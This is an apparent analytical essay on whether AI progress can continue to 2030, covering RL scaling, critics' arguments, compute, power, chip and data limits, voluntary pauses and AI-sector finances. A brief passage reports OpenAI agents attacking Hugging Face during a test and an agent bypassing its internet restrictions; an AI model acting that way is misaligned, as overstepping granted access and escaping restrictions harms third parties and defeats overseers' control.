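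He then compared RL with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more compute. Two earlier estimates suggest that matching one of these steps through longer reasoning takes about 1,000 times more compute per answer. For the same improvement, RL compute has to grow by twice as many factors of ten, so matching the step would take about a million times more RL compute.

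Ord thinks RL scales so badly because it gives the model little to learn from. In pretraining, the model gets a correction on every token, while in RL it may write thousands of tokens and then get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

Scaling up RL was still worthwhile at first because RL used so little compute that even a large increase added little to the total. The table extends Ord's example, in which RL compute starts at 1 per cent of pretraining compute and grows tenfold at each step.

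| RL compute, as a share of pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2 times |

Each row brings roughly the same improvement, but the later ones cost far more. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached the third row by July 2025. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close behind. He thought a further tenfold increase could bring one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, and called that "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

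Developers could still let models reason for longer, but they pay for that every time someone uses the model. In one of Ord's examples, the first reasoning models wrote chains of reasoning about 30 times longer than before, and most of the improvement came from the extra length. Ord concludes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a preprint of the same argument, that most future gains from RL will require models to write many times more reasoning tokens, which will raise running costs accordingly.

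Ord's numbers are rough. They come from a few curves, nearly all published by OpenAI, which had removed the figures from the compute axis of its o1 chart. But his main conclusion would hold even if the numbers were well off. Suppose that matching the gain from ten times longer reasoning took only about 30 times more RL compute, instead of 100 times. A GPT-sized step would still take about 30,000 times more.

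The weaker assumption is that the method stays the same. Ord's slopes measure how much models improved as developers scaled up the RL methods they were using in 2024 and 2025. A better training procedure, better practice tasks or a stronger pretrained model could each give more improvement for the same compute, and companies have a strong incentive to look for them.

Results since then favour this reply, though not decisively. Epoch's index rose at its usual rate between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, although Ord had suggested that the industry may have lost the ability to turn compute into intelligence. But he had also allowed for one more jump, and companies do not reveal how much of the later improvement came from RL, pretraining or longer answers. Finding out would require comparing successive models at a fixed number of reasoning tokens. Ord would be right if the newer models were better mainly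 when they could write more, and if this kept raising the cost of each completed task.

### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker, who used to lead the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, disputes the idea that more compute reliably improves performance. She asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), an essay on laws that single out models by their training compute. Her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast.

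Hooker's evidence is that small models now often beat much larger ones. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, an investor's commentary on her essay, gives two of her examples. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B, from Hooker's old laboratory, beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of its parameters. She also plotted two years of entries to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, and found that such cases were part of a systematic trend.

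Parameter count is a poor guide to training compute because it leaves out the amount of training data. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, whereas Falcon 180B was trained on about 3.5 trillion. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 7 × 10²³ operations for Llama-3 8B and 4 × 10²⁴ for Falcon 180B. Llama-3 8B therefore had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth of its training compute. That is still an impressive reduction, but much smaller than the parameter counts suggest.

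The small models in these examples are also newer, and they benefited from better data and training methods that their developers could use in larger models too. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3 was better than the 8-billion one. Comparing a new small model with an old large one shows how much methods have improved, but it doesn't show that size has stopped helping when the method is the same.

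Hooker's evidence therefore suggests a change in the source of progress more than an end to it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* is consistent with this reading, since it shows that reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years while training compute has continued to rise. These counts have become less informative because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose them for several of their most demanding models.

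Algorithmic progress may also depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. He illustrates this with mixture of experts, a design in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. In his example, which uses invented numbers, the design makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. If many improvements work like this, developers who gave up on larger runs would also lose some of their algorithmic progress.

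If large amounts of compute no longer gave developers much advantage, small, inexpensive models should have been competing for the top scores by 2026. They have become much more capable, but the best results still come from companies with some of the largest computing budgets. Hooker's case would be much stronger if a developer matched the best models of the time with a tenth of their training compute. Matching the best models from two years earlier that way would be weaker evidence, because ordinary algorithmic progress would produce the same result.

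### Missing abilities

The remaining arguments are about what language models learn. If these models lack something essential, extra compute could keep improving their scores without producing AI that can do most skilled work.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that advanced AI will need a different design, as Landymore reports in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*. He favours world models, which learn from physical data and not just language. A world model predicts how a situation will change, including the effects of the system's own actions, so the system can test plans before acting. LeCun argues that people learn much of this by watching and handling things, and that little of it is written down.

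He has also made a mathematical argument against models that write one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of introducing an error the model can't recover from, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens stays correct 37 per cent of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never does. But this assumes that a model cannot notice a mistake and go back. The o1 chart that Ord used is strong evidence against that assumption, because accuracy rose steeply as the model wrote more.

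LeCun's broader argument is harder to test because he does not give a date by which language models should stop improving. Their progress on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is at least some evidence against the view that they cannot learn how a new environment behaves, but those games are small and happen on a screen. LeCun's case would be much stronger if robots built on world models learned ordinary household work while robots built on language models failed at it with similar data and compute.

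Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, expects neural networks to remain unreliable. He thinks they handle cases that resemble their training data well but are undependable elsewhere, so they will keep inventing facts and making elementary errors. He wants developers to combine them with symbolic systems, which store facts and rules explicitly. One reply is that error rates have fallen a great deal, and that models can now check their work by running programs or looking things up.

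Marcus was too pessimistic about what models would achieve, but his predictions about reliability have held up better. OpenAI's agents became only slightly more dependable on short research tasks during 2026. Benchmarks also favour clear-cut tasks, as Naam notes, so they may miss the messy cases where Marcus expects models to fail. He would be wrong if models began to complete much longer ordinary tasks 95 or 99 per cent of the time, but there is little sign of that yet.

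Ilya Sutskever's doubts attracted more attention because he had done so much to promote scaling. He co-founded OpenAI and later left to start Safe Superintelligence. In November 2024 he told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that the field was now "back in the age of wonder and discovery". He also said that scaling the right thing mattered more than ever, so he was not rejecting scale altogether. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, which quotes him, argues that it is premature to declare the scaling of models dead.

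A year later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever called the new period an "age of research". He named generalisation as the main problem, because models need far more practice than people do and what they learn carries over less well to new situations. He compared a model to a student who spends 10,000 hours on competitive programming, and said that a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours will probably have the better career. He expected current methods to keep improving for some time and then level off.

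That levelling off had not happened by late 2026, and Sutskever had not said it would by then. METR's November tests, which found the models weak at judgement, give him some support. Developers can reply that a model trained on enough kinds of task needs to generalise less, because fewer situations are new to it. Such training may work for software, where practice tasks are easy to produce and check. It would be much harder for running a company, where decisions can take years to show results. Sutskever's diagnosis would be right if developers kept adding practice tasks and models improved only on closely similar work.

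Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founders, also spoke to Patel in late 2025. He complained that models do not learn from experience on the job. A new employee remembers corrections and gradually learns how the office works, but a model's parameters stay fixed after training, so by default nothing carries over from one conversation to the next. Karpathy thought that solving this and several other problems would take about a decade, so he was predicting slow progress rather than a stall.

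Developers partly get around the problem by letting a model keep notes and read them later. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own memory features, which suggests how much this can help. But the benchmark's games are much shorter than a job, and notes may be a poor replacement for skill that builds up over months. The most direct test would be to keep an agent in the same job for six months without retraining it and see whether it makes fewer mistakes at the end than at the beginning. If it did not improve, Karpathy's objection would still stand, however well the agent did on its first day.

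Progress could also stop for a reason none of these people has identified. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, told The Guardian that there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall" and fail to find a quick way past it. He still thought advances would probably continue.

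## Can computing power and data keep growing until 2030?

Computing power can probably keep growing fast until 2030, though more slowly than it did up to 2024. The compute used in the largest training runs was then growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), the first full estimate of the physical limits, found that it was technically feasible to keep up that pace until the end of the decade. By late 2026, the world's supply of new AI chips was growing about two and a half times a year. Voters, legislators and AI companies had also begun to slow the growth deliberately, an effect Epoch had not tried to estimate.

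### Where the growth came from

Fourfold annual growth means two doublings a year. Training runs had become about 20 per cent longer each year since 2010, which accounts for roughly a quarter of a doubling. The computation a dollar of chips could buy doubled every two years, which adds half a doubling a year. On those figures, the remaining one and a quarter doublings came from buying more hardware, worth about 2.4 times as much each year.

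Companies will soon be unable to increase training compute by running their chips for longer. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B for 72 days in 2024, and Epoch doubted that anyone would train a model for more than a year, because better methods would appear before the run ended. Future growth therefore depends mostly on how many chips companies can buy and power.

If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. The increase in compute from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, to GPT-4 was similar. Epoch estimated the largest run that each physical limit, taken separately, would allow by 2030.

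| Limit | What Epoch expected by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents for training | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within clusters | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |
| *Fourfold growth a year* | | *2 × 10²⁹* |

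The ranges are very wide. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is near the top of what one campus could power and near the bottom of what the chip supply might allow. Epoch expected power to run short first, then chips.

### Electric power

Meta used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. Each needed about 1,700 watts, including cooling and supporting equipment, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would take 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch expected chips to be four times as efficient by then, less precise arithmetic to double that efficiency, and the run to last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts (GW). All the data centres in the United States together used about 20 GW on average in 2024.

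Epoch's later estimates are similar. In April 2025 it projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need two million chips and 9 GW of power and would cost $200 billion, as PYMNTS reported in *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. In a paper with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch estimated that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 4–16 GW, according to a copy of the summary on the Longterm Wiki.

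Developers could afford this much electricity. Epoch estimated that even if they had to pay for new gas plants, power would cost only about 40 per cent as much as the chips. But supplying it could take too long. A gas or solar plant takes less than two years to build, but a transformer can take two years to arrive, and a new plant waits five years on average to connect to the grid. Transmission lines take about ten years, so work on a new line needed in 2030 had to start around 2020.

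The largest sites have so far grown quickly enough. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 MW, roughly a sixth of what the 2030 run would need. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year, according to *AI scaling*, Epoch's running list of its findings. Because chips have become more efficient, the power at the largest site has probably grown more slowly, at around 2.6 times a year. Two more years at that rate would bring it to 6 GW.

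A single campus is unlikely to reach that scale so soon, since even 5 GW was an ambitious plan for 2030. Developers can instead split a training run across several sites, as Google reportedly did for Gemini Ultra. But companies planned the data centres that are now finished years ago, so those sites are weak evidence about projects still waiting for a grid connection.

Epoch may also have overestimated the share of its power that a company would give to one training run. Its 2024 estimate assumed that AI in the United States would have 30 GW by 2030, that the largest company would have a third of that, and that it could use 80 per cent of its share, or 8 GW, for a single run. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* later put the actual split at roughly equal parts for training, experiments and serving customers. If only a third of the company's power goes to the run, it gets 3.3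 GW, enough for a run about half the size that the trend implies.

### Chips and memory

The 2030 training run would need nearly 20 million H100s or their equivalent. If one company could obtain a fifth of the world's supply, total supply would have to be about 100 million. Forecasts for H100 shipments in 2024 were 1.5 to 2 million.

Those H100s would take up only about 5 per cent of the relevant production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. Packaging, in which TSMC joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), was harder to expand than processor production. HBM can supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. TSMC planned to increase its packaging capacity by 60 per cent a year through 2026. Memory makers had sold nearly all their HBM until 2026, and one analyst firm expected production to grow 45 per cent a year. Based on these figures, Epoch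 assumed that the number of AI processors would rise by 30 to 100 per cent a year.

Supply has since grown near the upper end of that range. If each processor also improves by about 40 per cent a year, Epoch's assumption implies that the computing power of the AI chips sold will grow between 1.8 and 2.8 times a year. The computing power sold each quarter has risen about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch's *AI scaling*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped TPUs, the AI chips that Google designed, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. Forecasters had expected H100s to supply that much in all of 2024.

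These chips need fast memory, so memory production must have kept up with chip sales. Buyers may still have wanted many more chips. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to generate them, so companies increasingly need the same chips both to serve customers and to train models. Better chips and software make it easier to serve customers, as the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

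Training runs cannot keep growing fourfold a year if the chip supply grows only 2.5 times a year and nothing else changes. Making runs 20 per cent longer each year would raise their growth to threefold. To reach fourfold, the company with the largest run would also have to increase the share of the world's chips that it uses for training by a third every year, more than tripling it in four years.

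OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have some room to take a larger share of the world's AI compute, since together they used only 20–30 per cent of it in 2025. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But these companies are competing for compute with each other and with Google and Meta. If the largest training run grows threefold a year instead of fourfold, after four years it will be about a third of the size it would have been, and it will reach Epoch's 2030 figure about a year late. Capabilities might be delayed by less than a year, because methods would keep improving.

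### Text, video and practice tasks

By 2024 the largest known training sets held about 15 trillion tokens of public text and code. Epoch estimated that the indexed web holds around 500 trillion tokens after removing duplicates. Under DeepMind's "Chinchilla" scaling laws, developers should increase model size and data together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 500 trillion tokens would be enough for a model with 25 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, using the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

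This is a little over a third of the compute for the 2030 run. But model size grows along with the data, so compute grows with the square of the data, and the full run would need only about 1.6 times as many tokens. Epoch thought images and video could add the equivalent of 400 trillion tokens, which would be enough. That estimate counts a second of video as 22 tokens, which Epoch calls a guess, and researchers know little about how much training on images and video improves a model's reasoning. Much of the web is also useless for training. Building FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web text, meant discarding about 85 per cent of the original text. Developers can partly compensate by training on the good text several times.

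Developers can also have models write new training data. This works best where checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, a model can write many versions of a program, and the developer keeps those that pass the tests. Epoch estimated that generating enough good synthetic data would take about as much compute as the training itself, doubling the total compute for a run. If compute grows fourfold a year, that delays the run by only six months. The larger risk is that models trained heavily on other models' output get worse, or stop improving, when nobody can check the output reliably.

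Reinforcement learning needs practice tasks more than text, and developers can produce and check tasks far more easily for software than for management. A shortage of tasks would therefore probably slow progress in some fields more than in others, and this would not show up in figures for total training compute.

The AI100 panel claims that scaling is already running into data constraints. Figures OpenAI published in November 2026 give this mixed support. They measure how well its models predict pieces of the company's own code that it kept out of training. As Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-5.2 did about as well as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, and a data limit might explain that. But the predictions improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards, which OpenAI attributes mainly to long-term research and investment in compute.

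So if a shortage of data did hold OpenAI back, the company found a way round it. But the evidence is narrow. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and synthetic data should work best for code. Models could be running short of good prose or scientific writing even if these numbers don't show it.

### Delays within very large clusters

During a training run, chips must process a batch of text, exchange corrections and update the model's parameters before they can start the next batch. Adding chips speeds up each batch, but signals still take time to travel between chips. Developers can use larger batches to reduce the number needed, but beyond a certain size the extra text in each batch adds little.

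The distance between data centres is unlikely to limit the 2030 run. Epoch imagined data centres across the United States connected by an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. Each update would need two trips round the loop, which would take 110 milliseconds, so about 240 million updates would fit into 300 days. With 60 million tokens in each batch, the model could train on more than 10¹⁶ tokens, over ten times what the run needs.

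Traffic inside the cluster is a tighter limit, because chips that share the work on one batch have to exchange results at every layer of the model. In 2024, Epoch estimated that the resulting "latency wall" is at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP or higher. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, Epoch found in another paper that current hardware becomes inefficient beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the 2030 run, because chips spend more time moving data than calculating. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, runs would reach this size around the start of 2029. Developers could still go further, but they would leave part of each chip's capacity unused unless they found ways to use larger batches or built faster connections.

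### Votes and rules against data centres

Epoch AI looked at the question again in 2025 in *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind. It concluded that growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy would likely continue for the rest of the decade. It listed investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons why that growth might not continue.

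Data centres became a core issue for many voters in the American midterm elections of November 2026, and lawmakers in Washington and many states were drafting rules for AI by early December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink*. The complaints come mostly from local residents, who do not want the buildings near their homes and worry about the strain on electricity and water supplies. The Democrats won the elections, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30 per cent of the American capacity expected to open in 2028, as The Korea Times reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*. Investors, already nervous about borrowing costs, sold technology shares heavily.

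UBS's figure is for capacity at risk, so the actual loss could be smaller. Even losing all of it in a single year would have a modest effect. If the capacity added in America grew as fast as world chip sales, which double every nine months, losing 30 per cent of it would set builders back by about five months. Some of the chips would also go to other countries, or to American states that still want the investment.

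Lasting restrictions would be much worse, because each year's losses would add to the last. Their effects would take time to appear, since companies already have permits for some data centres and can keep building them, but many later projects still need approval. If a state stopped issuing permits in 2027, this would hardly affect that year's models but could substantially affect those of 2029. By then, companies would have little time to find other sites before 2030.

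### How long the pauses of 2026 lasted

AI companies also paused some of their own work in 2026, mostly for a few weeks at a time. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on models meant for release, as it announced on 18 August. It also delayed its largest planned RL run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic suspended its riskier RL environments for several weeks that summer. In September, after an agent had bypassed its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused training and other work in which its most capable models used tools. This pause had no set end date, but the Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume once it was confident in new safeguards.

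Anthropic later chose to put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November. The main reasons were to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. No security incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Pretraining moved from November to January 2027 and could slip further, while small-scale research continued, the Japanese site Mynavi News (2026) reported.

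Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It may be a substantial sacrifice in a race, but it slows the growth of compute only slightly. If compute grows fourfold a year, a run that starts six weeks earlier is only about 15 per cent smaller. During the delay, the company can also use the chips to serve customers or for safety research.

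### Proposals to set the pace

Amodei wants a longer delay than Anthropic could achieve alone. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent the time on alignment. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies coordinate on limits, and that governments then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. He thought slowing down in 2023 would have been pointless because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them.

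In the November essay, Amodei turned this into principles for a law. A model much more capable than its predecessors would be barred from helping to improve the next generation for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. Amodei would also let regulators stop the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. He prefers this to caps on compute. He gave no values for the thresholds and described Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

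Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a September essay that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common (The Next Web, *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). On 22 November he proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and not exceed them until they could monitor their models better.

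If a model gives probability p to the token that comes next, its error on that token is −log p. The average over a text is the log-perplexity, which is L in the scaling law for pretraining. OpenAI's figures were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. With natural logarithms, 0.91 means GPT-4 typically gave the right token a probability of about 40 per cent. A recent model at 0.76, or 47 per cent, began solving open mathematics problems one after another, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the probability is about 50 per cent, but he does not know which ones.

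A cap on perplexity has an advantage over a cap on compute because it also accounts for better training methods. A company that learned to train the same model with a tenth of the compute would fall below a compute cap but not below a perplexity cap. Developers can also estimate a model's prediction error from scaling laws before they start training, whereas they usually discover what the model can do only afterwards.

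Pachocki admits that perplexity has serious weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* lists. Companies train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity also doesn't capture long reasoning, so it misses most of what improved OpenAI's models between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity. As models approach it, Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger gains in intelligence, so evenly spaced limits would allow increasingly large gains in ability.

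The proposal is a way to measure a limit that nobody has set yet, and it had no agreed date when he published it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reported doubts from Microsoft's head of AI and researchers at Google DeepMind. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign that any other developer had agreed to it.

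### Why a chosen slowdown is not a winter

In an AI winter, funding and interest collapse, and neither collapsed during the pauses of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing frontier models, and Anthropic's shares rose 5 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). A paused company keeps its staff, customers and chips, so it can restart within days. A long pause could still help cause a winter if companies needed income from their next model to repay their debts.

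Chips also keep accumulating during a pause, which makes a long pause harder to maintain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to stop advancing frontier AI when one is six months behind the other. At first, the country behind would need 12 months to catch up with the stopped leader, because it mostly learns from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. After two years, the larger stock of chips would let it catch up in secret in 5.74 months. The leader has to detect the cheating and respond within that time, so a longer pause requires more monitoring.

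In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring after 18.9 months. Halving that cost extends it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and they assume that compute doubles every six months. If it doubled every nine months, as Epoch has measured for new chips, the time to respond would shrink more slowly. Countries that wanted a pause of several years would have good reason to limit new chips as well as training runs.

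### Which limits would bind first

The companies' own pauses were already a limit in 2026, but they caused delays of only weeks. The next and more important limit is the supply of chips, including packaging and memory. It is probably already holding growth closer to threefold than fourfold a year, since demand has exceeded supply and the largest sites have grown faster than chip sales. Epoch expected power to run short before chips, but so far chips seem to have run short first. Epoch did, however, also think power would be easier to expand.

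Power and permits are likely to become the tighter limit from about 2028, when the projects that voters and legislators are now contesting should open. If training runs kept growing fourfold a year, inefficiency inside clusters would become a limit around 2029, though slower growth would delay it. Public text would run short at about the same time, but video and synthetic data make that a softer limit. Even at fourfold growth, runs would not reach the latency wall until about 2032. A binding international agreement could come before any of these limits or not at all, and the physical estimates don't help predict when.

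## Would a financial crash stop AI progress?

A financial crash would probably slow AI progress a good deal without stopping it, because the existing chips, models and paying customers would still be there. Chips and power limit the growth of AI only while companies can keep paying for more of both. By early December 2026 AI shares had fallen a long way, but the largest technology companies' latest results still showed rising spending.

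### The fall that began in October 2026

The Nasdaq composite, an index of the shares on America's technology-heavy Nasdaq exchange, reached a record on 6 October 2026. Chip shares had already peaked in June. In late October the big technology companies reported third-quarter results, and Alphabet, Google's owner, lost 13 per cent of its market value in a day, according to Singh's *Is the AI investment boom losing steam?* The Nasdaq-100, which covers the exchange's largest companies outside finance, fell 6.7 per cent in October, its worst month since March 2025.

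On 5 November, two days after elections in which many voters backed limits on data centres, the Nasdaq Composite had its biggest one-day fall in 19 months. The index fell 5.52 per cent and Nvidia fell 9.26 per cent, according to Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff* (2026).

Traders usually call it a bear market when an index closes at least 20 per cent below its record close. The Nasdaq-100 briefly fell that far on the morning of 25 November, CNA (2026) reported, but it closed 17 per cent down. The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026) puts the record near 31,361 points, the day's low at about 24,900 and the close near 26,047. That morning the main index of chip shares was more than 43 per cent below its June record.

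The American market still had its best week in more than a year, as Troise (2026) reported in *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*. The Nasdaq composite closed at 24,773 on 3 December, up 6.6 per cent for the year, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 12/3/2026* (2026). AI shares fell again the next day. With an hour of trading left, Nvidia was down 8.1 per cent and the Nasdaq 2.4 per cent, according to Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

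Doubts about AI were only part of the reason shares fell. Inflation had reached 3.8 per cent, the government had proposed new tariffs, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. Nvidia's chief executive was also facing questions about advanced chips that had ended up in China. But chip shares fell much further than the rest of the market, so investors had clearly become more doubtful about AI.

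Lenders had become wary too. CoreWeave borrows money to buy AI chips and rents them out. By 25 November, its bonds due in 2031 yielded almost 18 per cent, while the American government was paying about 5 per cent to borrow for ten years. If investors expected to recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, that gap of 13 percentage points would compensate them for roughly a one-in-five chance of default each year. They probably thought the chance was lower, since investors also want a reward for taking the risk.

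At the end of October, insuring $10 million of Alphabet's debt against default cost about $84,000 a year. The price had reached a record by late November, but investors still saw far less risk in Alphabet than in CoreWeave.

Six weeks into the fall, investors were still willing to put tens of billions of dollars of new money into an AI developer. Anthropic floated its shares on 19 November at $83 each, above its planned range, and raised $81.3 billion, as Moran (2026) reported in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. About $79 billion of that went to the company, before fees, and the rest to existing shareholders. The shares opened at $111.50, fell as low as $73.85 during trading on 25 November, and stood 45 per cent above the offer price on 3 December.

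### What the companies spend and earn

Capital expenditure (capex) is spending on lasting assets, here mainly chips and data centres. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reported that the four companies planned to spend 77 per cent more than the previous year's $410 billion. Dan Ives, a usually optimistic technology analyst, expected the industry to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. After the elections he thought growth would then slow markedly, years earlier than he had predicted, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*.

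Singh reports that free cash flow, the cash a business generates after paying for its capital spending, was negative at Amazon, Meta and Alphabet in the third quarter. Amazon's deficit was nearly $35 billion, compared with a surplus of $430 million a year earlier, while Microsoft still had a surplus of $18.6 billion. Demand for cloud computing was strong, and these companies could restore their cash flow by building fewer data centres. They are therefore unlikely to go bankrupt, but data centres are the obvious thing to cut if shareholders lose patience.

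Big technology companies have signed contracts that make it harder to cut spending quickly. Meta's future spending commitments had reached $825 billion and Alphabet's were over $1 trillion. Earlier in 2026, Nikkei Asia estimated that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had $1.65 trillion of commitments that did not appear on their balance sheets, mostly for data-centre leases and equipment. Their reported debt was about $1.35 trillion.

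Anthropic's prospectus is the best source on what an AI developer earns. American listing rules require audited annual accounts, though companies can usually include unaudited figures for recent quarters. Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to about $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). It was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives $16.96 billion for the third quarter, 47 per cent more than in the second.

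Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for those nine months, mostly because of an accounting rule. The company had issued notes that investors could convert into shares. As its shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss even though it paid out no cash. Its operating result, which excludes that loss, was a profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. On revenue of nearly $17 billion, that is close to breaking even.

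Anthropic's spending commitments are more worrying. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports that the company has agreed to pay about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. More than $70 billion of this is due within a year. Four quarters of sales at the third quarter's level would bring in $68 billion, so Anthropic has to keep growing just to pay for computing. At its recent growth rate it would manage this easily, but if sales stopped growing it would soon need new money.

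OpenAI has not published a prospectus, and estimates of its income are less reliable. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article that relies on unnamed sources, puts its annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below the company's internal forecast. In September, Axios, also citing unnamed sources, had reported annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion, but OpenAI's finance chief later gave a figure close to $50 billion for the end of that month, so the lower estimate looks right.

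### What a year's capex has to earn

Suppose a company spends an amount K on data centres that last n years. Its investors want a yearly return of r, and a share m of the revenue is left after electricity, staff and other running costs. The revenue R that it needs each year is

R = K × r / (m × (1 − (1 + r)^−n))

This is the formula for repaying a loan in equal instalments, divided by the margin. If the assets last five years and must return 10 per cent a year, each $100 of capex must bring in $26.40 a year after running costs. For capex of $725 billion, that is $191 billion a year. If running costs take half of revenue, customers must pay about $383 billion a year for five years. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

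| Assumptions | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|
| Five-year life, 50% margin, 10% cost of capital | $383 billion |
| Three-year life | $583 billion |
| Eight-year life | $272 billion |
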